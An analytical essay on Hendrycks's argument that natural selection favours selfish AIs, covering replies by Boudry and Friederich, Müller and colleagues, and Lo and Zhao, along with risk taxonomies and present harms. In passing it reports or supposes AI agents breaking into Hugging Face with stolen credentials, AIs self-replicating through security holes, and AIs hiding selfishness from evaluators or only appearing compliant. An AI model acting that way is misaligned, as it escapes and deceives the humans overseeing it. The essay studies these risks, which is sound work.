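The book discusses evolution briefly in chapter 1 and over fourteen pages in chapter 7. The corresponding part of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* draws heavily, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, on Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Critics answer that 2023 paper, so their objections reach the book only where it repeats the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

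1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. These three conditions come from the biologist Richard Lewontin.
2. AIs will meet the conditions, because many developers will build varied systems, copy what works and compete.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and they will displace humans from control.

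"Selfish" here has a broad meaning that covers how a system behaves and implies no selfish motive. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) lists self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as useful for "information propagation", or getting more copies of a design into the world. In this sense, a program that spreads by replacing clerks could count as selfish even if it wants nothing. This broad meaning makes the third premise easier to accept but weakens the step to the conclusion, because a program can spread by replacing clerks without resisting its owner.

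Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He accepts that evolution sometimes produces altruism, though he doubts that AI development offers the right conditions for it. He also grants that unprecedented global coordination could end the competition that selection depends on.

### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the best-developed reply in *The Selfish Machine?* They accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, yet breeders made dogs docile by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection, saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich answer that the distinction is crucial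 to which traits emerge. They accuse him of starting from a definition broad enough to include breeding and then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction, and so far developers have decided which AI models to build, copy and release. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers borrow features from rival lineages, redesign whole systems at once and foresee some of the effects. Boudry and Friederich stress that none of this makes domesticated AI safe, since an army could select AIs for lethality, much as people have bred fighting dogs.

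Hendrycks expects competition to override the breeders' good intentions, because companies and governments will adopt whichever agents are most effective. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers can see that a plane has crashed, and engineers know how reactors fail. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI could go wrong in many more ways and that its inner workings are obscure, but they reply that breeders succeeded for millennia without understanding genetics.

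A dog does not know what its breeder is looking for, but an AI that did know could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, since a system must already be selfish before it has selfishness to hide. Their answer is good if natural selection has to explain where selfishness comes from. But selfishness might first arise because power is useful for almost any goal, an argument they deliberately leave aside. In that case their answer is less reassuring, because selection would only have to preserve the selfishness that breeders failed to notice.

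The editor of the journal issue that published their paper introduced it in a post titled *Does Natural Selection Favor AIs over Humans?* The editor judged that the paper shows the evolutionary idea has "serious problems".

### Selecting for one trait and getting another

Breeders can also produce traits they never chose. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty agents running on the same language model answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt.

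One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token, or fragment of text, that an agent produced. Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors and fell from 37% to 10% in the one that charged for tokens. The model needed to write out its working to get the sums right, so selection for brevity also reduced accuracy. One of the surviving prompts included the line "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy did not fall in a third set of runs, which had no selection, and this suggests that rewording alone did not cause the decline.

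The agents never learned the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless answers to selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it. The resemblance is loose, because agents that calculate badly do not seek power, and a customer who checked the sums would stop paying. But the result weakens the reassuring part of the domestication argument, because selection produced a trait that nobody had rewarded even though people set the rules and controlled all the copying.

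### The biologists' answer

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, joined the dispute in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They agree with Boudry and Friederich that human control is what matters, but doubt that it will last.

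Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes and answers their main objections. One is that anybody can copy and modify an openly released model, so users may select for virality or for evading filters even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry replies that breeding by many people is still breeding, as when medieval farmers developed crops without a central plan, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. This is a reasonable answer to the claim about convergence. It does little to address the harm from a system that someone has bred to be evasive, though Hendrycks's scheme would put that harm under malicious use.

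Müller and colleagues also argue that farmers select cattle for traits such as milk yield, which do not affect who is in charge, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other species. Boudry points to chess programs, which far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face could write code and use stolen credentials. Greater ability gave those agents more ways to escape control, even without any desire to dominate.

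In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that developers will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour, which can conceal rare but catastrophic faults. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security holes. They granted that this copying is not yet a product of evolution, which would also require inherited variation and competition over many generations. Still, if AIs can copy themselves, humans can no longer take their control over AI reproduction for granted.

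Boudry replies that the apparent deception of language models is imitation. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, which argued that selection works against deception because laboratories retrain models that show it. If laboratories remove the deception they detect, then success at deceiving does affect which traits survive. Neither side has measured whether deceptive traits are accumulating across generations of models.

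Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Such assessments would give the two sides something to test. Both sides already support restricting AI replication. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

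### When selection would favour helpful AIs

AIs might stay helpful because they depend on humans. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose members either spend resources helping people or devote everything to copying themselves. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But copies of the same system can all fail together, and people may then choose to restore the lineages that helped them.

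As a hypothetical example, suppose selfish copies triple in a normal period and shrink to a tenth after a shared failure, while the number of helpful copies stays the same in both. After one period of each kind, an entirely selfish lineage is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 times its original size, and an entirely helpful one is unchanged. A lineage that always produces equal numbers of both grows to 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 times its original size. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness, even though helpful copies do not multiply in normal periods.

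The advantage disappears if people cannot tell which AIs helped them or if AIs can restore themselves. It can also erode if people fail to check AIs, which is another collective action problem because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefit. Harsher penalties do not easily solve this, because when evaluation is imperfect they can reward AIs that only look compliant. Lo and Zhao describe how something like domestication could work, but they also give Hendrycks several reasons to doubt that it would last. Their model does not show how close present systems are to losing their dependence on people.

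### Four causes or another scheme

Boudry's reply about malicious breeders raises the wider question of how to classify AI risks. Hendrycks sorts them by cause, but he admits that his four sources correspond only loosely to the book's later chapters and that many risks fall under more than one source. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which Bengio chaired, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption to jobs. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database compiled from many earlier frameworks, classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. It also sorts them into seven subject areas, including misinformation and discrimination.

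The schemes would classify the Hugging Face attack differently. Under Hendrycks's scheme it would combine organisational risk with rogue AI, while under the International Report's it would be a malfunction. Under the MIT scheme it would be harm caused by an AI before deployment, but intent is hard to classify because the agents broke in deliberately, though nobody at OpenAI meant them to.

The AI race fits least well among Hendrycks's four sources of risk. A race often causes harm through the other three, so a count of disasters based on the scheme would include some twice. The scheme is more useful for choosing remedies, because different sources need different ones. For example, a better security team can prevent a theft but cannot stop competitors from pressuring each other to rush. The scheme is a poor checklist of all AI harms, however, because it has no obvious place for a lawful product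 that invades people's privacy by design.

### Whether catastrophe deserves the space

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the outlook behind textbooks like Hendrycks's. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new technology slowly, and that people can remain in control of it. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, which are close to Hendrycks's four sources of risk, but they recommend building resilience over designing policies around superintelligence. Slow adoption would make the Autonomous Economy story much less plausible, since almost every company in it has to hand over its work, but it affects the Bioterrorism story much less, since that requires only one group with one leaked model.

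Hendrycks can answer that severity matters as well as likelihood. His chapter on safety engineering covers tail events, which are rare but so large that they can dominate the average loss. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people means an expected loss of a million lives. But this calculation is only as reliable as the probability used in it, and Hendrycks gives no probabilities for his scenarios.

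Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious harm. They would plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution can also cause deaths, as when governments suspended a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused, but he takes seriously an exception for truly catastrophic and irreversible dangers. His objection has some force against banning a technology but very little against teaching students about its dangers, which has far smaller downsides.

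### Present harms

In the introduction, Hendrycks leaves many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, to other writers who he thinks already cover them well. Critics of the emphasis on catastrophe fear that it draws attention and money away from people AI is already hurting.

Hendrycks replies that present and future harms are connected. The book partly supports him. Chapter 1 has a section on persuasive AIs, and chapter 6 has about ten pages on fairness and bias and several more on inequality. A public that cannot agree on basic facts would also struggle to regulate dangerous systems. But this connection does not determine which harms should take priority. Better safeguards against engineered viruses, for example, do not help someone who was refused a loan by a biased algorithm.

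In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used survey experiments on 10,800 people to test whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the concern, but it does not settle the dispute over whether work on existential risk takes research money and legislators' time away from other problems.
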